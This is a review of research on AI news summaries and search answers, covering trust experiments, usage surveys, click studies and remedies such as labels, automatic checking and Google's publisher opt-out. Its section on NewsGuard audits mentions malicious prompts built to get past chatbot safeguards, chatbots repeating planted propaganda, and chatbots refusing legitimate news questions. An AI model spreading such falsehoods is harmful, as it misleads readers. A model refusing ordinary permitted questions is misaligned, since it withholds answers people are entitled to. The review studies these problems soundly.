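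The label in the accident experiment did not help people resist a falsehood. The experiments by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt and by Prajod and colleagues could measure only trust, because neither compared true articles with false ones. If their articles were accurate, a label that lowered trust in them may have made readers' judgments worse.

Studies by Xu, Dash and colleagues and by Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured a different outcome, persuasion. A reader persuaded by a summary may have learned something or been misled, depending on whether the summary was accurate. Neither study tested whether readers could tell accurate summaries from misleading ones.

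A signal helps readers tell true claims from false ones only if it differs between the two and is correct. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's fact-checks of 40 political headlines, half of them true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines, but called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. A reader who doubted every headline that ChatGPT did not confirm would have doubted 17 of the 20 true ones. The fact-checks came from ChatGPT 3.5, and current models would probably do much better.

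### Do links help readers judge an answer?

Links differ between well-supported and poorly supported answers, so they could improve readers' judgment if readers used them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of links on 4,927 participants, a sample representative of American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime and what the government was doing about inflation. Some saw the text without links and others saw it with links, which were either valid or invalid (broken or invented, for example). Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answer was on a seven-point scale.

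Links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and bad links did this as well as good ones. That is a problem for products whose links often fail to support the answer or lead to error pages, as the audits of AI Overviews and Grok 3 found.

Li and Aral found that readers' trust did not depend on whether the evidence offered to them was real. They varied the quality of the links but not the truth of the text, so the experiment did not test whether a link makes people believe a false answer. Links significantly raised trust for three of the nine questions, on inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six, which included vaccines, immigration and gun control.

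Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw AI text without links, so the links encouraged some people to look further. People who trusted the AI answers more spent less time on them, but this is only a correlation. Trust may make people less careful, or people who read quickly may also be less critical.

Li and Aral also tested colours that marked how confident the AI was in each passage. The colours lowered trust in the answer as a whole, and lowered it more when they marked only doubt than when some marked high confidence. Because participants rated whole answers, the experiment can't show whether the colours helped them spot weak passages. Showing participants Google's explanation of how AI search works had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

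Participants also trusted the same text less when they thought AI had produced it than when it appeared as ordinary search results. This result was less robust than the one about links, because its statistical significance changed in one of the researchers' checks.

This experiment resembles AI Overviews more closely than the others do, because the answers came from a real product and the links were clickable. However, its questions were about long-running policy debates, and readers who want to know what happened an hour ago may be more willing to accept whatever answer they see. Li and Aral note that only search companies can test such designs on real searches, and they doubt that the companies would publish the results.

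## Surveys and click records: whom readers trust and what they check

Surveys and browsing records can show how many people come across AI summaries in daily life and how many check them without being asked, which experiments cannot show because researchers choose what participants read. Survey percentages are easy to misread because a survey may put one question to everyone, another only to people who use AI for news, and a third only to those who click on the AI's links.

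### How many people see the summaries

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country in August and September, according to fg-zettelkasten's online reading notes on the report, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). YouGov used quotas to match each country's population instead of random sampling, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

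The report's lead author set out the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab. In the week before they were surveyed, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine, 24% had seen a label noting that content was made with AI, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. These percentages cover everyone surveyed, whether or not they choose to use AI.

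Only the 20% figure is specifically about AI news summaries. The search answers could have been about other topics, such as recipes or bus times, and Google was still limiting AI answers on some news. When the Reuters Institute tried UK searches about the Iran war for *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google restricted AI Overviews on the latest events but allowed them for background questions. The 24% figure could include labels on illustrations or on whole articles.

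People can also report only what they noticed. The 20% leaves out any readers who didn't realise that AI had written Bloomberg's bullet points, and includes any who mistook an editor's bullet points for AI text.

*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports an August survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In it, 59% of US adults said they saw these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Another 9% weren't sure how often they saw them. Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

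Browsing records suggest that AI summaries were already reaching many people in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing histories of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Only 647 of the 900 searched Google on a tracked device that month, so the share among those who did was roughly four in five.

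### Trust among users and non-users

The Reuters Institute also runs a larger survey, the Digital News Report, and questioned almost 98,000 people in 48 markets for the 2026 edition. It covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not AI answers in search engines. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. The UK had the lowest use of any market, at 4%, and the lowest trust in chatbots' answers, at 6%.

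Across all markets, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. The share trusting chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. The institute does not specify whether "users" means everyone who uses a chatbot or only those who use one for news, but the figures suggest the second. If 10% of people are users, these rates give an overall share of 19.7%, which rounds to the published 20%. If the group included everyone who uses a chatbot, it would be much larger and the overall share would be well above 20%.

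Some of the remaining 83% of non-users may neither trust nor distrust chatbots. Simon notes that many people have no clear or strong view about whether AI output is trustworthy, and someone who has never asked a chatbot for news has little basis for one.

The gap between 44% and 17% also doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. People who expect good answers are more likely to try a chatbot, and those who get bad ones may give up and join the non-users. Either would produce a gap even if using a chatbot never raised anyone's trust. Countries with more trust in chatbots also have more people using them for news, and the correlation is strong (an R² of 0.81, on a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*), but it doesn't show whether use increases trust. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people before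 and after they began using a chatbot.

People who use chatbots for news are also more likely than average to follow it closely. The institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", its term for the most frequent and interested news consumers, compared with 22% of all respondents. They may notice more errors than most people would because they already know the story from elsewhere. If chatbots spread to people who follow the news less, trust among users could rise or fall simply because the mix of users had changed.

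The nine-country survey found much higher trust, with 72% of those who used AI for news trusting it. Only 9% of people used AI for news in the six countries that the institute has surveyed every year since 2024, so if the 72% held there too, about one person in fifteen would both use AI for news and trust it. The gap between 72% and 44% is probably due partly to the choice of countries and partly to the questions. The nine-country survey asked people about the answers they had received for a particular purpose, while the Digital News Report asked about news from chatbots in general, and people can be satisfied with recent answers but still wary of chatbots as a source.

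People's reasons for using AI come from a different group of respondents than the 72%, which may explain why the two seem to contradict each other. Asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language, and 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Simon presents convenience as the main reason, but respondents could evidently choose more than one, since these three shares alone add up to 141%. Simon does not specify whether the respondents were all AI users or only those who use it for information, but they were not just the small group that uses it for news.

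Someone may also trust a chatbot without choosing the reliability option. For example, they may trust both the chatbot and the BBC, and use the chatbot because it is quicker.

### Why 4% and 44% do not conflict

The Digital News Report also asked people how often they click through from a chatbot to the original news source, and why. Several of the resulting percentages look incompatible because they are based on different groups of respondents.

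| Share | Of whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Everyone surveyed in 27 markets | They always or often click through from a chatbot |
| 42% | People who use chatbots for news | They always or often click through |
| 51% | Chatbot users who click through | They do so because they want more detail |
| 44% | Chatbot users who click through | They do so to verify the news |
| 43% | Chatbot users who click through | They do so to find out more about the source |

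The 4% is low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. In these 27 markets 9% did, and 42% of 9% is about 4%. The institute calculated the figure for everyone to compare chatbots with search engines (19%) and social media (17%), which have far more users. Among each platform's own users the differences are small (42% for chatbots, 44% for search and 36% for social media).

The 44% is a share of only those chatbot news users who click through, and it doesn't measure how many of them there are. Even if all chatbot news users, 9% of the population, clicked through at least occasionally, those who did so to verify something would make up about 4% of the population (44% of 9%).

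The Decoder's summary of the report invites confusion between two percentages with different bases. It puts the 44% of active users who trust AI news beside the "only 4 percent" who regularly click through, so a reader would naturally take both as shares of users. The article later mentions the small user base, but it also concludes that people could check AI claims and don't, although about two in five users say they do so regularly.

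Readers may misreport how often they check sources. In the Reuters Institute podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the report's authors, said that people may not remember what they did and may give the answer they think reflects well on them. Because responsible readers are expected to check sources, people are more likely to overstate how often they do it than to understate it. The answers also range from 26% of users in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, and it is hard to know how much of that gap reflects behaviour and how much reflects different ideas of what "often" means.

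*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a commentary in Press Gazette, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is lower than the 42% but doesn't refute it, since most ChatGPT users are not asking about news. The figure should also count as evidence from an interested party, because a low click rate supports publishers' case for payment from AI companies.

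Some readers check the news without clicking a link. A third of chatbot news users told the Reuters Institute that they ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This may be a sensible way to start checking an unfamiliar website, but it is less useful when readers doubt the chatbot's own summary.

### What people do when nobody asks

Pew's browsing records, which don't rely on users' memory, cover 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

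Pew's 1% figure is the best available measure of how often people follow an AI Overview's citations, but it is probably a little too low. Pew counted clicks on only the first three cited links. It also relied on a contractor who reran the March searches in April, so any search that produced a summary only in April was counted even though the user had no citation to click. On phones, Google sometimes showed no sources until the user tapped "Show more". These problems could not plausibly account for the gap between 1% and 42%.

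Readers who leave the search page may still be looking for information. Pew treated a session as over when the user left the browser for five seconds or more, so a reader who opened the BBC's app to check a startling claim in an AI Overview would be counted as having ended the session.

A more serious weakness of the comparison between 8% and 15% is that Google shows AI summaries mostly for questions and longer searches, and a person who asks a simple question may need no further page with or without AI. A year later, four Pew researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They used a statistical model that accounts for a search's length, whether it is a question, whether it contains both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. The difference remained. For a short search that was not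 a question, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high when an AI Overview appeared. The gap was narrower for longer searches.

Their results for ending the session depended more on the type of search. The odds of ending it, calculated from their coefficients, were about 60% higher when an AI Overview appeared for a simple search, but only about 20% to 30% higher when one appeared for a question. People who asked questions were more likely to end the session even without an AI Overview.

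Chapekis and colleagues use the same 900 people and the same month, so their study is not a replication, and they make no causal claim. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a study from outside Pew, is a stronger test. Its 1,065 American participants installed a Chrome extension and used Google as they normally would for up to two weeks in January and February. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Participants generally did not work out what the study was testing.

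When Google produced an overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no click by 33%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reported that a June revision of the paper put the reduction at 39.8%.

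The click rates are far higher than Pew's, but the studies counted clicks differently. Pew recorded whether the next page a person visited was one of the results, while Agarwal and Sen counted all clicks, so one search could add several. Their participants were also active desktop users recruited from a site that pays people to take part in research. The relative differences are close, with 47% fewer clicks in Pew's records and 38% fewer in the experiment. Some of the remaining gap may exist because overviews appear more often for certain kinds of searches, which affects Pew's comparison but not the randomized experiment.

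Overviews appeared on about 42% of the searches in the experiment, compared with 18% in Pew's data ten months earlier. The difference is consistent with the rise in the number of Americans who say they see overviews often, but the samples differ too much to treat it as a growth rate.

Chartbeat, which measures website audiences, found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 publisher sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's overview. Changes in Google's ranking or in people's interest in the news could also have contributed, so this figure doesn't show how much of the drop the summaries caused.

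When there is no overview, most people have to open a page to get an answer, so many of the lost clicks were ordinary reading rather than checking. Without those clicks, readers lose the chance to notice an error by accident. Someone who reads an article about an arrest warrant learns that there has been no arrest, even if they were not trying to verify anything.

Participants whose AI overviews were removed rated their searches as easy and the results as good as other participants did. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without a measurable benefit to users. The study does not support that conclusion for accuracy, because it measured participants' satisfaction and not whether they had found the right answer.

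The survey answers and click records can't show whether people exaggerate how often they click, because they measure different things. Among people who use search engines for news, 44% say they always or often click through, while Pew's users clicked a result in only 15% of visits even when no AI summary appeared. The first figure is a share of people asked about news in 27 markets, whereas the second is a share of visits and covers every kind of search in one country. Only 5% of the AI summaries in Pew's data linked to news websites. To measure any exaggeration, researchers would have to ask people about their clicking and track the same people's browsers.

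### Whom readers hold responsible

Publishers fear that readers will blame them for errors in summaries they did not write. The closest survey evidence is from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 2,000 British adults aged 16 to 75 in April and May 2025 and held six online workshops. Its report, *Generative AI and Audiences*, found that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still hold media brands directly responsible. The BBC, an interested party, published the full report.

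The finding only partly supports the publishers' fear. Ipsos asked about AI in the media, and it is hardly surprising that people hold the BBC responsible for what it publishes. The survey doesn't establish whether a reader who sees a false line on a lock screen blames the BBC, Apple or both. "Responsible" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the organisation that caused an error, should have prevented it or should now correct it, and a reader might reasonably name a different organisation for each.

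In another Press Gazette commentary, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, Reeves (2026) uses a survey to argue that AI answers get their credibility from the publishers they cite. If so, citing a well-known publisher would make a false answer more believable and put the publisher's reputation at risk. The argument is plausible, and experiments have found that even broken links can raise trust, but publishers again have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

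There is little sign so far that false summaries have done lasting damage to individual outlets. In the Digital News Report, trust in the most widely used news brands held up better than trust in news overall, which fell to 37%, its lowest since the survey first measured it in 2015. This is only weakly reassuring, because most people may never have seen a false summary attributed to a familiar outlet, and those who did may not have recognised it as false.

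Human checking seems to restore some confidence, though how much depends on the question asked. In the Ipsos survey, 43% said they would be more likely to trust AI in news if someone fact-checked the output. In the nine-country survey, according to the notes on fg-zettelkasten, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with news made by AI under human oversight, and 67% with news made by people. Both results may be right, because a person can be more likely to trust something and still be uncomfortable with it.

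### General trust and one false headline

All these surveys measure opinions of AI or news in general, but a reader who sees a summary has to judge one claim. A person who tells a pollster that AI is untrustworthy might still have believed "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", because it appeared to be a BBC alert. A basketball fan who trusts chatbots would probably have dismissed the story about Klay Thompson and the bricks. In such cases, readers' prior knowledge and the name they see may matter more than their opinion of AI.

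A trust percentage also cannot show whether readers believe true summaries more than false ones. To measure this, a survey would have to show people specific summaries, some true and some false, or record the summaries that appeared on their phones and ask about them a day later.

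## Which design choices reduced errors or harm

A change to a news summary product can make errors rarer, show them to fewer people, make them easier for readers to detect, or direct blame to the company responsible. Some changes do only one of these. When Apple suspended its news summaries in January 2025, the false alerts stopped, although its model was as error-prone as before. The notice that Apple added later may lead readers to blame Apple for a false alert, but it doesn't stop them from seeing the alert.

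Measuring whether a design change reduced errors or harm requires comparing the product with and without the change while keeping everything else the same. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, and they often change several things at once, as Apple did when it brought back its news summaries.

### Labels, links, sources and editors

Apple, Google and X all attach a label or warning to their summaries. Researchers have tested labels in randomised experiments, so the evidence is better than for most remedies, but the results are discouraging. Altay and Gilardi found that people believed headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. A label may still help readers blame the right company for an error. Researchers could test this by showing people the same false alert with and without Apple's notice and asking who made the mistake.

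Links to sources should make errors easier to detect, but few readers follow them. Li and Aral found that even bad links raised trust.

Restricting the sources a model can use addresses the most common cause of chatbot errors, which is failing to find the right page. Google said in 2024 that it had limited the use of satire and user posts, but it published no error counts from before and after. Browser summaries are an extreme case of restriction because they use only the page the reader has chosen. The articles still failed to fully support 17.2% of the summaries' sentences, so restricting sources leaves many errors in how models read and condense a page. A restriction may also backfire if it is only an instruction to the model, as the EBU suspects its own instructions did with Gemini.

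The BBC and McClatchy require human review before publishing, respectively, "At a glance" summaries and AI versions of stories, but neither has reported how many errors its reviewers remove. They could find out by keeping each AI draft and grading it and the approved version by the same rules.

### The EBU and BBC's standard for a good answer

Any such grading needs a standard. The EBU and BBC published one alongside their audit, in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It sets four criteria for an answer to a news question:

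- **Accuracy.** Names, numbers and dates are correct, and quotations match the source's exact words and name the right speaker.
- **Context.** The answer includes the facts and viewpoints that a user needs, and conveys how certain each claim is.
- **Opinion and fact.** The answer attributes opinions to the people who hold them and makes clear when the assistant is adding its own judgment.
- **Sourcing.** Key claims have relevant sources that the user can check, because no editor has checked the answer.

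The toolkit lists 38 ways an AI answer can fail, 14 of which concern sources. One example of faulty reasoning comes from Georgia's public broadcaster, which asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and answered that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. Google's answer about Hulk Hogan's death contained a similar mistake.

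Refusing a legitimate news question is also on the list, so a chatbot that avoids errors by refusing more questions would improve on one criterion and do worse on another. Some criteria are hard to meet in a very short text; a one-line phone notification, for example, has no room for opposing viewpoints.

### Checking summaries automatically before display

Software could compare each summary with its source and correct or withhold it before anyone sees it. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested a version that also consults other sources. The test used 100 news summaries, 43 faithful to their article and 57 with a small planted error, such as a wrong name, date or number.

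Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the summary's factual claims.
2. For each claim, the system gathers the first 2,000 characters of the article, up to three Wikipedia introductions and up to five web search results.
3. Two other models each score how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
4. If the average exceeds 0.5, the first model rewrites the claim and leaves the other words alone. The process can repeat up to three times.

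The system left the faithful summaries intact, but it also left most of the planted errors in place. An AI grader's average factuality score rose from 67 to 69 out of 100 for the false summaries, and from 81 to 82 for all 100 summaries. The average probability that a false summary contradicted the correct version fell from 72% to 69%, which is equivalent to completely fixing about two of the 57 false summaries. When Xie and Ni replaced the model that extracts and rewrites claims, the system changed none of the 100 summaries.

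Three people with graduate training in journalism or related fields also rated 50 summaries before and after the process, without being told which version was which. The average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, while readability barely changed.

This improvement is hard to reconcile with so few corrections. An average rise of 0.36 across 50 summaries totals 18 points, and one summary can gain at most four, from 1 to 5. Unless the raters scored identical texts differently, the system must have changed at least five of the 50, and probably more. The 50 may have included an unusually large share of the corrected summaries. Without a count of the changes in that sample, the human ratings are weak evidence that the method works.

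This small effect may understate what automatic checking can do. The two models that scored the claims, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, are well behind current ones, and the threshold made the system cautious. The model that Xia and colleagues used to audit browser summaries agreed with human labels on 94% of sentences, so a newer checker might catch far more errors.

Speed is another obstacle. Xie and Ni's system took about a minute per summary, which a publisher could accept for bullet points on an article, but few people would wait that long for a search answer. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 25 of 1,000 sentences contradict their article, the rate in the browser audit, and a checker catches 20 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Deleting every flagged sentence would then remove 20 errors and about 49 sentences that did not contradict their article.

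### When chatbots stopped refusing

A chatbot that declines to answer avoids errors, but it also withholds some correct answers. NewsGuard's audits show what happened when chatbots almost stopped declining. NewsGuard tests each chatbot on ten false claims about the news, using three prompts per claim, according to Euronews (2025). One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Testing ten chatbots this way produces 300 answers.

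NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table also includes NewsGuard's monthly audits of 11 chatbots for June (NewsGuard, 2025) and July (*July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025).

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Refused to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
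| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard called the change over the year a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots could now search the web, so they stopped declining questions about recent events, but they also began repeating false claims they found there.

The yearly figures fit this explanation. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and gave false answers to 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered the refused prompts with the same error rate, the share of all prompts that got false answers would have risen to 26%. It rose to 35%, perhaps because the refused prompts were harder. In that case, the chatbots had been refusing many prompts they would have got wrong.

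But the chatbots may also have become worse at the prompts they were already answering. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, yet a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time, according to The Decoder. It had not refused any of the prompts in 2024, so a drop in refusals cannot explain the change. Since it was one of ten chatbots, it alone accounts for nearly five points of the 17-point rise.

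Fewer refusals can explain at most a third of the rise in repeated falsehoods from July to August 2025, because refusals fell by five percentage points while repeated falsehoods rose by 15. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a single false claim that every chatbot repeated could add ten points. NewsGuard blamed the poor June result on breaking news, when false claims spread before reliable reports were available.

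Web search both reduced refusals and exposed chatbots to pages planted by propagandists, which makes the effects of these two changes hard to tell apart. To separate them, someone would have to give one model the same prompts and search results in every trial, but allow it to refuse in only half of them.

Some chatbots stopped refusing prompts without having high error rates. In August 2025, when no chatbot refused any prompt, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025).

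Refusals also kept some correct answers from users. The share of prompts that got a correct debunking rose from 51% to 65% over the year, so the chatbots gave 14 more useful answers per 100 prompts, along with 17 more false ones. NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which counts refusals as failures, improved from 49% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Refusing one of the malicious prompts may not harm honest users at all.

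Refusals would lose more acceptable answers on ordinary news questions. About 20% of answers in the EBU audit had a significant accuracy problem, so refusing questions at random would lose roughly four acceptable answers for each one with such a problem. Abstention is useful only if the product can detect which answers are likely to be wrong, which Bing apparently could not do in the summer 2026 propaganda test.

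Later results have been somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Lin and Blachez reported an even lower rate in August, 24%, but only for pro-China claims. The chatbots may have improved, or the claims may have been easier to debunk.

### Letting publishers opt out

Publishers can now keep their work out of Google's AI summaries. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give them this choice on 3 June 2026, in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA had the power to do this because in October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal designation that lets it set rules for a dominant company's conduct.

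The order requires Google to:

- let publishers withhold their content from AI answers in search, from Google's other AI products and from the training of its models;
- leave a publisher's ordinary search results unaffected by its choice, and not retaliate in other countries;
- tell publishers how users engage with their content in AI features, and which visits come from those features;
- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear way for readers to open it;
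- explain to the public how it uses and attributes publishers' content.

Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers. The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers shown to users in the UK. Google must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months for the first year.

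Google began testing an opt-out on the day of the order. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promised that sites using it would not rank lower in ordinary results, but noted that they would receive no traffic from the AI features. Sites are included by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. The control became available worldwide on 31 August, according to Abu-Fadel's (2026) *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, an AI-drafted, human-edited article. Publishers must opt out of all the AI features, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, or none.

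Few publishers seemed eager to opt out of Google's AI features. Chris Dicker, who runs the company that owns the website Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" until they knew how many visits they would lose. One site opted out to measure the loss and estimated that the AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks, though its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Other publishers may have no choice, because new deals with Google prevent them from opting out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*).

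Google released the missing click data to publishers worldwide at the start of December, according to Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026). Google said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) reported a lower rate in the AI features for most of the websites he checked, but warned that they were not a representative sample. The data also can't show how many visits a publisher would have received without the AI features.

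The European Commission is still examining whether the opt-out gives publishers a real choice. In July it sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). A separate EU decision against Google's search business does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

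By opting out, a publisher can stop Google's AI from misreporting its articles, but the AI can still attribute a claim to the publisher that it found elsewhere. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false claim to Le Point because of a video imitating the magazine, and withholding Le Point's articles would not have removed that video.

### Complaints and corrections

Several publishers wanted the CMA to go further and require Google to correct misattributed content on request. The CMA refused because Google's index covers several billion websites, and a significant share of them might complain. The CMA accepted that Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide useful information, though publishers cannot see what Google collects. It added that a dissatisfied publisher could withdraw the affected pages.

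That would not have helped the publishers in the Munich case, because the false overview drew on someone else's page. They needed a way to get the false statement corrected. The CMA says its separate rule on fair ranking covers AI Overviews and requires effective ways for businesses to raise concerns, but that rule is about how Google ranks results.

The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google disclose measures of its answers' accuracy. It said that publishing figures for Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google must still explain how it measures accuracy, but outsiders will continue to depend on audits for error rates.

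Correcting a false summary, as happened with X's summary about Kyoto, reduces the number of people who see it but comes too late for those who have already read it. Corrections work best for text that many people see over a long period, and can do little for a phone notification that is read once.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Where it was tried | Most likely benefit | Does a comparison isolate it? |
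|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels | Apple, Google, X | Blame falls on the right company | For belief, yes; the label experiments did not measure blame |
| Naming and linking sources | AI Overviews, chatbots | Errors are easier to detect | For trust, yes; Li and Aral did not test detection |
| Restricting sources | Google Search, browser summaries | Fewer errors | Google has published none |
| Human review | BBC, McClatchy | Fewer errors | Neither publisher has released one |
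| Automatic checking | Xie and Ni's test | Fewer errors | Yes, but the effect was very small |
| Abstention | Apple, Google, chatbots | Fewer people see errors | Apple's suspension stopped the alerts; the chatbot audits do not separate it from other changes |
| Reporting and correction | X, Google | Fewer people see an error after its correction | Individual cases only |
| Publisher opt-outs | Google | Less blame for publishers | One site's estimate, for traffic only |

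### Close calls

The value of withholding an AI answer or summary depends on what readers get instead. When Apple switched its summaries off, people saw the original alerts, which were accurate and only slightly longer, so they lost almost nothing. A search engine that withholds an AI answer still shows links, although these can also be wrong. A chatbot that refuses to answer may leave the user with nothing. The same error rate can therefore justify withholding a summary on a lock screen but not an answer in a chatbot. For breaking news, a chatbot could link to recent reports without summarising them, which would still give users some of the benefit of an answer.

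Human review probably prevents more errors than automatic checking, although only automatic checking has been tested in a controlled comparison. That comparison found a tiny benefit from an older system, while an editor with the article open can correct most of the mistakes described in the newsroom cases. The two also work well together, because software could mark doubtful sentences for an editor to judge, and false alarms would then take a little time but remove no good text. No editor can review Apple's notifications, so automatic checking and abstention are the realistic options there.

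Links are worth keeping even though few readers click on them, because the few people who check them can expose errors for other readers. Because Google had linked to its source, the Munich publishers could show that the source did not mention them. Links also let auditors test 98,020 claims in AI Overviews. But a link helps only if the page supports the claim. The CMA may judge Google's attribution partly by how many links it shows and how much users trust the answers, and both could rise while the links got worse, since bad links also increase trust. Checking a random sample of links against the claims beside them would be a better measure.

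Opt-outs could make summaries less accurate. If reliable news sites leave and unreliable ones stay, Google's model will have worse pages to draw on. Nobody yet knows how large this effect would be, because so few publishers have left. The page-level controls due by March 2027 would let a publisher test it by withholding a random half of its articles, asking Google the same kinds of questions about both halves, and comparing the number of errors and visits.
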